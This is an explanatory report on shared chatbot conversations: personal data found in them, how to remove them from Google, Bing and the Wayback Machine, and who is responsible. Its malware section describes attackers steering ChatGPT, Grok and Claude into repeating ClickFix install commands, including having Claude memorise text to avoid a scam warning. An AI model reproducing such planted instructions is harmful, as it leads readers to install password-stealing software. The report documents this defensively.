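The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 ChatGPT conversations and analysed the 47,000 that dated from June 2024 or later and were mainly in English. Its staff sorted a random sample of 500 by topic. They also used AI to classify 2,000 chats, including those 500, following methods OpenAI had described in its research.

The Washington Post found that about 10% of the chats seemed to involve people discussing their emotions. It concluded that users were "overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship, not productivity tasks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*. The 10% figure gives little support for "companionship", unless many people sought company without mentioning their feelings.

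The newspaper also counted about 17,500 cases in which ChatGPT began its reply by agreeing with the user, with words such as "yes" or "correct". According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No*, this happened about ten times as often as a "no". "Yes" is often the right answer, and the count may also partly reflect which chats people share, since someone who has won an argument with ChatGPT's help has a good reason to send the conversation to a friend.

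The newspaper gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the 500 chats that people classified. That margin accounts for the chance that the sample differed from the other archived chats, but not for the difference between archived chats and the much larger number that nobody shared.

### How many chats contained personal data

The best evidence on this question comes from Mollaeefar and colleagues, who analysed 100,342 of the shared chats they had collected in August 2025. Of these, 87,035 came from ChatGPT, 10,736 from Gemini and 2,571 from Copilot. ShareChat can't be used to answer the question because its makers removed personal data before releasing it.

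The team examined only what users had typed. It first used a program to find items with a recognisable format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replace them with placeholders. It then ran a language model on its own computer to find personal details that pattern matching would miss and to rate how serious each disclosure was.

The researchers found personal data in 8,131 chats, or 8.1%. The rate was 7.0% for ChatGPT, 9.8% for Gemini and 36.8% for Copilot. The Copilot sample was small, and the reason for its high rate isn't clear. The overall rate mostly reflects ChatGPT, which supplied 87% of the chats.

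The 8,131 chats contained 9,623 disclosures. The table shows the most common types, leaving out disclosures that fell into more than one category.

| Type of data | Disclosures | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 | Mostly addresses |
| Personal profile | 2,217 | Names, family details, jobs |
| Identification | 1,030 | Government ID numbers, account names |
| Contact details | 829 | Email addresses, phone numbers |
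| Financial | 447 | Card and bank details, tax numbers |
| Health | 327 | Illnesses, medication, mental health |
| Login and access | 250 | Passwords, software access keys |

About three-quarters of the disclosures were low-risk, such as a detail that could help identify someone only in combination with others. The researchers rated 1,984 as high-risk, typically because a name or email address appeared alongside sensitive information, and another 247 as critical, a level that includes passwords, identifiable people's health records and data about children. Because a chat could contain more than one disclosure, at most 2.2% of the chats in the collection had a high-risk or critical disclosure, and at most 0.25% had a critical one.

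The detector made many mistakes. Three privacy experts read 200 chats and decided by majority vote which ones contained personal data. They found it in 100, and the detector had caught only 69 of these. It had also wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100.

These errors affect the ranking in the table. In the test sample, the detector reported location data about twice as often as the experts did, because it treated ordinary mentions of cities as disclosures. It also missed many job titles and employers. The most common type may therefore have been personal profiles rather than locations.

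The errors also make the overall rate uncertain. The experts judged that 31 of the 117 test chats the detector had passed as clean contained personal data. If the detector missed personal data at the same rate across the whole collection, about 31% of the chats would contain it instead of 8%. This extrapolation is unreliable because the researchers deliberately included chats with and without privacy problems in the test sample, but it shows that the true rate could be several times the published one.

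The study deliberately excluded the chatbots' replies and users' uploaded files, although the experts noticed CVs and medical prescriptions among the files. It also had no separate categories for religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, because these usually emerge from context and are hard to judge consistently.

Results can vary greatly with how broadly researchers define personal data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversation logs, whereas Mollaeefar's team recorded only 327 health disclosures in more than 100,000 chats. The higher figure includes people who gave their age, gender or occupation while asking about health or fitness, which many readers wouldn't consider a medical disclosure.

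Long conversations were more likely to contain personal data. It appeared in 20% of the 2,036 chats that were too long for the model to process in one piece, and 60% of the disclosures in these chats came in the last quarter of the conversation. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may grow more trusting as they talk, but also accept the simpler explanation that complicated problems take longer to discuss and require more detail.

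This study didn't cover Grok, which had the largest reported exposure, or Claude. Its rates varied so much among the three chatbots it did cover that they can't simply be applied to Grok or Claude.

### The sensitive material

The most intimate chats concerned health and relationships. Fast Company found ChatGPT users discussing addiction, physical abuse and serious mental health problems. Some feared that AI models were spying on them. Readers could probably identify a few of these users from the details they gave. Grok users had asked about medicine and psychology, according to Martin, and some of the exposed Claude chats dealt with healthcare.

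Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the BBC that leaked chatbot conversations had revealed people's full names and locations, and details of their mental health, businesses and relationships. These details are more dangerous together than alone, because a name links an otherwise anonymous account of an illness to a particular person.

Work material was also common in the press reports. The ChatGPT chats that 404 Media examined included what appeared to be the text of non-disclosure agreements and discussions of confidential contracts. TechSpot described Claude chats containing CVs with contact details and employment histories, and a request to draft an unpublished blog post about a cloud security project. A leaked contract can harm an employer or client who did not choose to share the chat.

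Other chats could get their users into trouble. Digital Digging found about 100 in which students had ChatGPT do their academic work, which put them at risk of failing a course. In another chat, a person who claimed to be a company lawyer asked how to pay as little as possible for land whose owners didn't know its value. A user in an authoritarian country had asked for a story attacking its president, and the context could have revealed who the user was, which might have led to arrest.

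Some Grok chats were dangerous mainly to other people. Martin found instructions for making illegal drugs and a bomb, working malware, methods of suicide and a plan to assassinate Elon Musk. According to the article, security professionals testing Grok's limits probably wrote some of these prompts. The BBC also saw users testing what the chatbot would say.

People often write in the first person when they use chatbots to write stories, play roles or try out imaginary situations, so fiction or an experiment can be mistaken for a confession. The chat alone can't prove whether the supposed lawyer was real. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) notes this problem in its review of a sample of messages, and does not count first-person statements in riddles as personal disclosures.

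### How harmless the chats were

Most of the chats would probably have caused no trouble if strangers had read them. Digital Digging, which published some of the most alarming examples, said that most were harmless. Fast Company found that many contained no personal or identifying details. 404 Media saw many requests for LinkedIn posts, which people write to be published.

Journalists reported the exceptions. Searching for words such as "confidential" or "diagnosis" will turn up alarming examples even if they are rare, so these examples can't show how common such chats were. The study by Mollaeefar and colleagues is a better guide to that because it didn't start with striking cases. Its rates are uncertain, but they suggest that most users who shared a chat disclosed little that could identify them.

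Most of the chats were harmless, but the researchers found more than 2,200 high-risk or critical disclosures. An exposed password or medical history is just as serious when the other chats are about recipes. The harmless chats also did little to hide the sensitive ones, since anyone could find those by adding a search term, at least where Google had indexed the text.

### Whether shared chats resemble private ones

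People choose which chats to share, so shared chats aren't a random sample of their conversations with chatbots. Yan and colleagues expect users to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. For the same reason, Mollaeefar and colleagues call their 8% figure a lower bound on the rate of personal disclosure in chatbot conversations generally.

That reasoning is plausible, but some people share a chat because it is personal. A user might send a partner a long conversation about their relationship, or show a doctor a discussion of symptoms. Such a chat could reveal more about the user than their average question about cooking.

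Selection also occurs after the user presses Share. Archives and search engines are more likely to find links posted publicly, and people tend to post chats that are funny, useful or impressive. Chats sent privately to a friend are probably more sensitive and less likely to enter a collection. Chats that users regretted sharing and deleted before the researchers tried to open them would also be missing.

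Work chats are probably underrepresented, because an archive can't save chats from business plans whose links open only within an organisation. This could help explain why The Washington Post saw so few productivity tasks. OpenAI's study of consumer use found that users asked ChatGPT to do something, such as draft a text or write a program, in 40% of messages, and asked for information or advice in 49%. It described self-expression as a niche activity. The large share of advice in the Post's sample therefore fits OpenAI's findings better than the newspaper's emphasis on companionship does.

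The nearest comparison for personal data is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, which covers participants' ChatGPT histories. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of their 1,242,109 messages. The share of conversations with personal information was probably higher, since a conversation usually has several messages.

The lower figure for shared chats, 8%, supports the idea that people reveal more in private, but the real difference is probably smaller than the two figures suggest. *Inferential Privacy Leakage* used 20 broad categories and a different language model, while Mollaeefar's detector covered a narrower range of details and missed many of them.

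The selection may also differ between chatbots. ChatGPT users whose chats appeared on Google had generally ticked a box that Grok did not offer, so the indexed Grok chats may be closer to what people would send only to a friend. A better test would use volunteers' complete chat histories, record which chats they had shared and with whom, and apply the same detector to every conversation.

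## Removing shared chats from search results and archives

Suppose a ChatGPT user shares a chat that contains their CV and later finds it on Google. By then, there may be copies on OpenAI's server, in several search indexes, in a web archive, in a researcher's download and in strangers' screenshots. The user can take down the original page with a few clicks, but other people control the remaining copies and have different rules about who may request removal.

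### Links, chats and accounts

The user should turn off the share link before contacting a search engine, because Google's and Bing's public removal forms are for pages that have already been removed or changed. ChatGPT lists shared links in Settings, under "Data controls", with buttons to delete one or all of them. According to TechWiser, a deleted link returns a 404 error, the standard response for a missing page. Claude users can set the chat to "Private" in the Share menu or use a similar list in their privacy settings. Anthropic says the link stops working immediately. Grok lists shared links at grok.com/share-links.

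People who want a record of what they have shared on ChatGPT can request an export of their data. The export includes a file called shared_conversations.json, which lists the title and link identifier of each shared chat.

Turning off a shared link leaves the conversation in the user's account. On ChatGPT, deleting the conversation also disables its link, but some other actions that sound protective leave the link active. The table is based on OpenAI's help page of December 2026.

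| Action in ChatGPT | Effect on share links |
|---|---|
| Delete the link | The link stops working |
| Delete the conversation | Its link stops working, but a link to an associated scheduled task still works |
| Delete the account | Conversation links stop working, but users should delete links to scheduled tasks first |
| Lock the chat | The link still works, without any messages sent while the chat is locked |
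| Opt out of model training | None |

ChatGPT's "Archive" button keeps chats in the user's account rather than deleting them, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. Deleted chats disappear from the user's history immediately. OpenAI removes them from its systems within 30 days unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons or has already separated them from the user's account.

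Anthropic's help page on public links doesn't explain what happens to a link when the user deletes the chat, so it is safer for Claude users to turn off the link before deleting the chat. Users of any chatbot can check whether an old link still works by opening it in a private browser window.

Deleting a link doesn't remove the separate copy that a recipient gets by continuing the conversation in their own ChatGPT account.

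### Google's two removal tools

Once the link is dead, Google should drop the page after its crawler next tries to fetch it, which Google says can take months. Until then, searchers can no longer open the chat, but they may still see the snippet, the short extract under the title in Google's results. In the CV example, the snippet could include a phone number.

The user can speed this up with Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool, a form for people who don't own the website. It requires a Google account and the page's address exactly as it appears in the results. Processing can take a few days. Google removes the listing if the page is gone, but rejects the request if the page is still up and hasn't changed. A colleague whose details appear in the chat can also use the form, but only after the person who shared the chat has turned off the link.

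Each request covers one address. To remove an image from the results, the user has to submit the addresses of both the image and the page it appears on. This could matter for Grok, whose preview screenshots have their own addresses.

Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool* lets the verified owner of a website hide pages from Google's search results while they are still online, and one request can cover every address that begins the same way. OpenAI could use it to hide everything under chatgpt.com/share/, but a ChatGPT user couldn't. Google usually processes these requests within a day, although it doesn't promise to accept them. The owner can also clear only the snippet, which leaves the page in the results without a description until Google indexes it again.

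Hiding a page this way lasts only about six months, and anyone with the address can still open it. For permanent removal, Google tells owners to delete the page so that the server returns a 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone") error, put it behind a password, or add a noindex instruction. Google calls noindex the least secure of these options and notes that removing the content also protects against other search engines that might ignore noindex. A user who turns off a link is therefore better protected than one who leaves it on and relies on the company's noindex instruction.

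In 2025, OpenAI asked Google to remove the chats and added noindex tags that Google's crawler could read, so the chats were unlikely to return when the removal request expired. By December 2026, its help page again described share pages as "not intended for search-engine indexing", an assurance missing from the June FAQ.

If Anthropic used Google's temporary removal tool to clear Claude chats from search results in July 2026, the removal will expire around the end of January 2027. The addresses of chats that are still shared could then reappear, unless Anthropic has lifted the robots.txt block that Search Engine Journal found.

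### Why other search engines took longer

Shared chats disappeared from Google's results first in both years. In a 2025 update reproduced in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*, PCMag attributed the delay at Bing and DuckDuckGo to OpenAI's change still "rolling out to all users". That explanation was probably mistaken, because the change removed a checkbox in ChatGPT, which does not affect pages that a search engine has already listed.

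ZDNet still found some Claude chats on Google on the morning of 27 July 2026, but they appeared to be gone by late afternoon, according to Horne. The Decoder reported that the chats stayed visible longer on Bing and Brave Search. Jacobs reported in *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* that they had also appeared on DuckDuckGo.

This is partly because a company has to ask each search engine separately to remove the links or wait for that engine's crawler to return. Reporters and Reddit users were mostly searching Google, so OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to start there. The coverage doesn't show when either company contacted Bing or Brave.

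Bing can be slow to remove a shared chat if no one requests it. Sirri (2025), an independent adviser on Microsoft's support forum, told a user that Bing might take a week or a month to revisit a page. DuckDuckGo gets most of its ordinary links from Bing, so it has to wait for Bing to update. It tells people to send removal requests to Bing first and says the changes will then carry over automatically.

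Brave's own crawler must fetch a page again before Brave can act on a new noindex instruction, and it does not fetch pages that Googlebot is not allowed to fetch. In Claude's case, the robots.txt block would therefore have prevented Brave from seeing the noindex instruction, just as it did Google.

The table shows what someone can do about a listing that remains after they have turned off the link.

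| Search engine | What to do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Submit the Refresh Outdated Content form | A few days, or possibly months without a request |
| Bing | Use the Content Removal Tool | Faster than waiting a week or a month for the next crawl |
| DuckDuckGo | Ask Bing first | Updates automatically after Bing does |
| Brave | Submit the form for missing pages or email not-found@brave.com | Brave gives no time |

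Microsoft recommends the Content Removal Tool for information that is no longer on a website but still appears in Bing, but the tool doesn't always work. In *Bing Webmaster Content Removal Tool not working*, forum user synchropsy (2025) described trying to remove deleted pages that had contained personal information from Bing. Bing responded that the address still worked, asked for a word that had disappeared from the page, and rejected every word the user entered.

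This is only one complaint, and it didn't concern a chatbot. A possible cause is that some websites show visitors an error message while their servers send the code for a working page, which would mislead an automated check. A chatbot company can avoid this problem by returning a 404 or 410 code for dead share links.

### The Internet Archive's copies

The Wayback Machine gives each saved page a new address on archive.org. The saved copy can therefore stay online after the user turns off the original link, and a noindex instruction the company adds later doesn't affect the copy.

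In August 2025, Henk van Ess of Digital Digging and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur found more than 100,000 archived ChatGPT chats. Van Ess then asked Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, about them. Graham replied that the archive had not received or honoured any large-scale request to exclude addresses under chatgpt.com/share. He added that if OpenAI asked, "we would probably honor that request".

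OpenAI had therefore asked Google to remove the chats but had not made a similar request to the best-known web archive, even though one would probably have worked. Graham's statement came less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the discoverability option, so the company may not have got to it yet. OpenAI didn't respond when Digital Digging told it about the archived copies.

The public could no longer open the archived chats within a few months, although Growtika's article, reposted by the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures), had described them as "permanent". The evidence comes from Hakan, a cybersecurity reporter who tried to download the whole set. In *Edition 5* of the newsletter readwrite, Hakan describes getting a list of saved ChatGPT share pages from the Wayback Machine and extracting 101,464 captures to download. A script fetched more than 10,000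 pages in about three days before Hakan stopped it. A few days later, every request returned a 403 error, meaning the server refused to provide the page.

When the query that had produced the list also stopped returning anything useful, Hakan concluded that the chats had all been removed. The errors alone could have meant that the archive had blocked him for downloading too much. He gave readers a similar query for OpenAI's main website that he expected to work, which suggests that the archive had excluded the share pages specifically.

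Hakan's article mentions The Washington Post's November 2025 analysis and came out before the newsletter's next edition on 12 December, so the copies had become inaccessible by then. Hakan doesn't report who requested the exclusion, but given what Graham had said, it was probably OpenAI.

The archive may still have the files. *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine/Former exclusions*, by the volunteer web-preservation group Archive Team, records many exclusions that the archive later lifted. The earliest known exclusion, for xenu.net, had ended by February 2024. If the archive only hid the ChatGPT chats instead of deleting them, it could also make them available again.

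Hakan checked only ChatGPT's pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* had found chats from other companies in the archive too, and it isn't clear whether those are still accessible. In 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that third-party services might archive shared Claude chats, but it did not tell Horne whether it had asked any of them to remove copies.

### Asking the archive to remove one chat

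Users can ask the Internet Archive to exclude a shared chat without waiting for the chatbot company to act. According to the archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, they should email info@archive.org with the page's address, the period they want excluded and the period when they controlled the site or account. Staff review each request, but the archive doesn't guarantee an outcome or give a deadline.

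The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form accepts requests from the owner of a website's domain and from the holder of the online platform account that "directly posted" the page. This seems to cover someone who pressed Share in ChatGPT, although the form doesn't mention chatbots.

Proving who created a shared chat could be difficult, because the share page usually doesn't show the creator's name and the archive asks people not to send screenshots as verification. The list of link identifiers in ChatGPT's data export might help. Requesting the export before deleting the link would be sensible, in case deletion also removes the link from the list.

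A person who appears in someone else's chat has a weaker case because, according to the form, a mention of someone's name is typically not enough for an exclusion. The person can still email the archive to explain the problem, and there is a separate procedure for intimate images published without consent.

### Downloads and screenshots

Excluding pages from the Wayback Machine doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The Washington Post and the researcher who supplied 404 Media had downloaded large sets of chats, and Hakan still had about 15,000 pages in December 2025. The user with the exposed CV would have to find everyone who had a copy and ask them to delete it, although data protection law may give some users a right to demand deletion.

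Hakan also worried that the downloaded pages might reveal more than the chats themselves. In *Edition 6*, Hakan (2025) describes finding IP addresses, which can indicate a person's approximate location, in the pages' code. A colleague, Christo Buschek, tested whose addresses these were by opening a shared chat with and without a VPN, a service that changes the IP address a website sees. The address in the code changed too, so it belonged to whoever was viewing the page, not the person who had shared it. The archived pages appeared to contain only the addresses of the Wayback Machine's computers.

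Some holders of these copies have tried to limit further exposure. Digital Digging, for example, didn't publish the addresses of the archived chats it described, and offered Deleur's technical analysis only to its members. Copied chats can also end up in training data for language models. Yan and colleagues suggest this use for ShareChat, but say developers should filter the data further before using it for public products.

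Screenshots are even harder to trace. If a stranger keeps one on their phone without posting it, the user will probably never know it exists. If someone posts one on a forum or social network, the user can ask that person or the website to take it down. Anthropic tells Claude users to contact any site that has saved a copy. The chatbot company can't delete the image, and turning off the original link has no effect on it.

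## Shared chats used for marketing and malware

Some people publish chats because they want strangers to read them. In 2025, marketers discussed using shared Grok chats to promote businesses on Google. By the end of that year, criminals were using shared ChatGPT and Grok chats to trick people into installing software that stole their passwords.

### Why a shared chat helps someone reach strangers

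A share page is free to publish and has an address on a well-known website such as chatgpt.com. People who check the address before clicking see the name of a company they trust. Many security tools also rate a link by the reputation of its website, and an employer whose staff use ChatGPT can't simply block the whole site.

A user can also steer a chatbot towards a particular answer, or have it repeat text the user wrote. The instructions on the shared page then appear to come from the AI and not from an outsider, as IT Brew (2025) points out. A reader who saw the whole conversation might notice the steering, but Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes attackers who cleaned up the earlier dialogue before sharing.

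Criminals had long used other companies' websites in this way. Kaspersky, a security company, lists malicious documents on Dropbox, fake login pages in Google Docs and malware in comments on GitHub. Unlike a stranger's file on Dropbox, a stranger's shared ChatGPT conversation can easily look like advice from the service itself.

### Grok chats written for search rankings

In August 2025, search engines could list any shared Grok chat, so a marketer could publish a page on grok.com and hope customers would find it on Google. Nolan, summarising the Forbes report, explains that a business could script a chat that mentioned its products alongside the words customers search for. The chat could also link to the business's website, and search engines treat links from other sites, known as backlinks, as a sign that a page is worth showing.

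Marketing through shared chats resembles "parasite SEO" (SEO is search engine optimisation, or raising a page in search results). 404 Media uses the term for attaching a product to a page that already ranks high, for example by commenting under a popular Reddit thread. A new Grok chat starts in a weaker position because it benefits from the website's reputation but has no ranking of its own.

Accounts differ on how far the marketers went. Nolan says they discussed the tactic. *When Grok Goes Public*, an article by the marketing agency SEO Sherpa, claims that people on LinkedIn and the forum BlackHatWorld were already writing chats designed to rank, and that Google indexed them instantly. The article doesn't name a business that gained customers this way or a search in which such a chat ranked well.

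Getting a page into Google's index is much easier than getting it onto the first page of results. Nolan says it is unclear whether the tactic works and notes that Google might treat the chats as spam, which would hurt the business's visibility. Neither Nolan nor SEO Sherpa reports a fair test, which would involve publishing several chats on grok.com and comparable pages on an ordinary new website, then tracking where each ranked.

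OpenAI added noindex tags to ChatGPT's share pages in 2025, which prevented this kind of marketing there. It may have remained possible on Grok, since Kravcenko reported in May 2026 that some of Grok's share pages still lacked a noindex instruction.

### Chats that led to password-stealing software

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert about a Mac infected with Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals passwords and other data. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces the infection to a Google search for "Clear disk space on macOS". Links to a shared ChatGPT chat and a shared Grok chat appeared near the top of the results, and both chats gave step-by-step instructions for freeing up storage.

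The user opened the ChatGPT chat and copied a command from it into Terminal, the Mac program for running typed commands. The command downloaded the malware. Huntress found similar results for several other versions of the question, which suggests that the attackers targeted people with full disks.

The malware asked for the Mac's password, checked that it was correct and used it to take control of the computer. It then collected saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found either of two popular wallet apps, it replaced the app with a fake that asked for the wallet's recovery phrase, which would let the attackers take the money. macOS didn't warn the user, because its check on downloaded apps doesn't cover commands that people paste into Terminal.

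The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025) repeats the attack on a virtual Mac and points out that users could have spotted the fake password prompt because it displayed each character they typed, whereas the real one displays nothing.

Kaspersky found a similar trap for people searching for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A link led to a shared ChatGPT chat disguised as an installation guide. Following the guide installed AMOS and a backdoor that let the attackers control the Mac remotely. In this kind of trick, which security companies call ClickFix, the attacker persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, often by presenting it as a repair or a test to prove they are human.

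In a third campaign that December, shared ChatGPT chats about cleaning up a Mac sent readers to pages that imitated GitHub. The command on those pages installed MacSync, another password stealer. *進化する悪意*, a Japanese-language report by the British security company Sophos, gives the best available evidence of the campaign's reach, because the company's researchers queried the attackers' visitor counter. By 22 December, the counter had recorded thousands of presses of the "Copy" button, including 10,807 on one site that the attackers had registered two days earlier.

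Sophos cautions that people who pressed the button were not necessarily infected, since some may have copied the command without running it. The counter also covered the fake GitHub pages, not the chats, so it can't show how many visitors came from ChatGPT's website.

### Advertisements or ordinary search results

A noindex instruction can keep a shared chat out of ordinary search results, but it can't stop someone from paying Google to advertise the link. It therefore matters whether victims reached the chat through an ordinary search result or an ad.

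Kaspersky and Sophos both found paid advertisements. Huntress is less clear about whether its two links were advertisements. It places them "above organic results", meaning above the unpaid ones, which is where Google often puts advertisements. But it also describes the chats as "surfaced organically" and blames manipulated search rankings. Its later overview, *The AI Attack Surface*, still calls the chats high-ranked and emphasises that crawlers can reach them.

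Other evidence suggests that the Huntress case also involved advertisements. When The Eclectic Light Company ran the same search, the ChatGPT link was at the top of Google's sponsored results. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that the victim clicked a sponsored link. An unpaid listing for the ChatGPT chat would have been surprising, because OpenAI had added noindex tags to its share pages four months earlier. An unpaid listing is more plausible for the Grok chat.

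Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) states that criminals promote a chat by either buying an advertisement or using search optimisation. Both are possible, but the article gives no example of a malicious chat that reached the top of the search results without payment. The best-documented victims reached the chats through advertisements, so noindex would not have protected them.

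Advertisements are also hard for outsiders to check. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, a report for the company Push Security, found that advertisements for malicious chats were difficult to reproduce, probably because the attackers had limited them to certain places or times. Two researchers who search Google for the same words may therefore see different results. In Push Security's data, people reach four in five ClickFix attacks through search and not email, but this figure covers all ClickFix attacks and doesn't separate paid results from unpaid ones.

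### Claude and newer kinds of page in 2026

The practice continued in 2026 and spread to Claude. In February, attackers used advertisements to send people to malicious published artifacts, according to Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026). Some of the advertisements came from Google Ads accounts the attackers had taken over. Anvilogic says the Mac security company Moonlock found more than 15,600 exposed users across two versions of the attack. Rescana's *Claude LLM Artifacts Exploited to Distribute Mac Infostealer Malware* also credits Moonlock with the number but describes it as views of a single artifact. Views are the safer reading because one person can open a page several times, and neither reading is a count of infected computers.

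On 10 May, the security engineer Berk Albayrak reported a Google ad that sent people looking for Claude's Mac app to a shared Claude chat. The chat posed as an installation guide from "Apple Support" and led to MacSync. The news site BleepingComputer found a second such chat the same day, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026).

Later that month, Push Security found attackers using a ChatGPT feature that displays code as a working web page. They used it to build a fake notice, hosted on chatgpt.com, which claimed that ChatGPT was too busy and told visitors to download the desktop app. The download button led to another website that copied OpenAI's download page and supplied malware for Windows and Mac. This second site showed automated security scanners the harmless website of an unrelated company.

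eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* points out that the notice had a different kind of address from an ordinary shared conversation. It was also more deceptive, because a careful reader may be suspicious of a shared chat that tells people to paste a command into Terminal, but a notice that a website is busy and recommends its app seems ordinary. The main sign that the notice was fake was a pair of buttons at the top of the page, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which a real error page wouldn't have.

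In June, the security company Trend Micro described a larger operation that had run for seven weeks. The attackers advertised fake versions of AI tools for programmers, first on GitLab pages and then in shared Claude chats. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Claude.ai shared chats to spread ClickFix instructions and MacSync malware* reports that Trend Micro tracked 106 malicious hostnames (website names) in six waves. That figure counts the attackers' infrastructure, not chats or victims. Taiwan was among the places most affected.

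The main targets were software developers, Fadilpašić reports in *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* (2026). Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), says developers are attractive targets because their computers often hold valuable passwords and access keys. Developers also install many genuine programming tools by pasting a command into Terminal, so a malicious instruction to do the same looks normal.

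Attackers also used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure and publish on OpenAI's website. In September, Huntress reported one called "Plus 5.6", which sounded like an official model. Keverenge (2026) reports in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* that it sent people to a fake security check with instructions to run a Windows command. The resulting malware could give attackers access to files, the webcam and the microphone. The targets had been searching Google for ChatGPT, according to Palmer (2026) in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*.

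Like shared chats, custom GPTs let anyone, including attackers, put their own text on a page of a trusted website. Blocking only malicious chats would still let attackers use custom GPTs.

### What the companies did

When Kaspersky investigated ChatGPT's shared chats, they already had a line above the conversation describing it as "a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". This label was accurate, and a careful reader could work out that a stranger was involved, but it didn't warn that the stranger might have controlled what ChatGPT wrote. Someone in a hurry to install a browser could also easily miss the label.

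Claude's labelling helped the attackers because the malicious chats displayed the name "Apple Support", which was more convincing than an anonymous label would have been. Moonlock opened a Claude account with only an email address and gave it the same name without any identity check.

Moonlock also tested whether Claude would object to the instructions. When asked to reproduce the attackers' text, Claude added a scam warning at the end of the chat, but the testers could still create a public link. Moonlock thinks the attackers avoided the warning by having Claude memorise and repeat their text. Even so, the test suggests that Anthropic could try checking chats for dangerous instructions when someone presses Share.

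Anthropic banned malicious accounts and added measures against abuse, according to OffSeq's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, which doesn't specify the measures. Bans have limited effect if an attacker needs only a new email address to return.

The Google advertisements disappeared sooner than some of the chats. The sponsored links in the Huntress case stopped appearing while The Eclectic Light Company was preparing its 11 December article. When Moonlock published its report on 15 May, the advertisements for the malicious Claude chats also seemed to have gone, but the chats were still online five days after the first public warning.

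Malwarebytes advises people not to click sponsored results, or at least to check the advertiser's name in the menu beside the advertisement. A hijacked advertising account may show the name of a real business, but that business is unlikely to be OpenAI or Anthropic. Kaspersky suggests asking a chatbot whether an unfamiliar command is safe before running it. When Kaspersky tried this with the instructions from the fake Atlas guide, ChatGPT warned against following them.

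## Responsibility and the law

Criminals who put malware instructions in shared chats are to blame for the harm they cause. People disagree much more about who is to blame when an ordinary user's chat appears in Google's search results. Chatbot companies say the user chose to publish it. Google says the chatbot company controls whether search engines can list it, and critics say the company designed a button people were bound to misunderstand.

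### The companies' case

Anthropic made the fullest version of this argument in July 2026, when it told Nolan that anyone who shares a conversation is "making that content publicly accessible". The argument has a lot in its favour. Users have to pick a chat and press a button, and the dialog states that the link will work for anyone who has it. Anthropic can't control what a recipient does with the link, any more than an email provider can stop someone forwarding a message. Some users also need links that open without an account.

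This explains why the Claude and ChatGPT episodes exposed only shared chats, not whole accounts. It doesn't fit Grok, whose users could not keep shared pages out of search results and whose unshared chats were open to outsiders in 2026. It also leaves out the companies' technical mistakes. Anthropic's statement covers one way an address can get out, as Search Engine Journal points out, but not the conflict between Claude's crawler block and its noindex header.

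In its statement, Anthropic also stressed that nobody can guess a share link, which suggests that the link protects the user, but it described sharing as making the chat public. A user deciding whether to share a medical question needs to know which point to rely on.

The security expert Bruce Schneier summed up Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem" in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (2026). That is a fair summary of Anthropic's statement, although the company now promises on its help page to put a noindex instruction on every shared chat. This weakens its argument, because it shows that Anthropic could reduce the risk without asking users to do anything.

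### Google's case

In 2025 a Google spokesperson told MediaPost that no search engine controls which pages are public, and that publishers have "full control" over whether search engines index them. Another spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said much the same in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google*. Adriance added that Google honours site owners' settings if they are implemented correctly.

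Google can't tell from a web page whether its author meant it for only a few colleagues. If it excluded every page that might be personal, it would also lose millions of blogs and forum posts whose authors want readers. Google's argument also explains why it listed Grok's share pages in huge numbers but dropped ChatGPT's once OpenAI had added noindex tags. Google's Bard team had to fix the problem on its own pages in 2023, like any other publisher.

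But publishers don't have "full control" over what appears in Google's results. Anthropic had told Google's crawler not to fetch shared chats, and Google listed their addresses anyway. Google's decision to list blocked addresses has a reasonable purpose, since people may search for a government agency whose website blocks crawlers, but Google could make an exception for addresses that contain long random strings. Google also told MediaPost that it removes pages itself in limited circumstances, largely guided by local law.

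### The critics' case

The BBC noted that Claude's share option told users "anyone with the link" could view a chat but didn't mention search results, according to IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Shared Claude AI Conversations Found Publicly Searchable Online*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that users could reasonably take this to mean only the people who receive the link. It recommends clear warnings and separate options for sharing a link privately and publishing a chat.

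The critics can point out that the companies knew far more than their users. By July 2026, Anthropic had seen search engines index shared conversations from Bard, ChatGPT, Grok and its own product. Their account also explains why Grok's share button surprised even an expert like Nathan Lambert.

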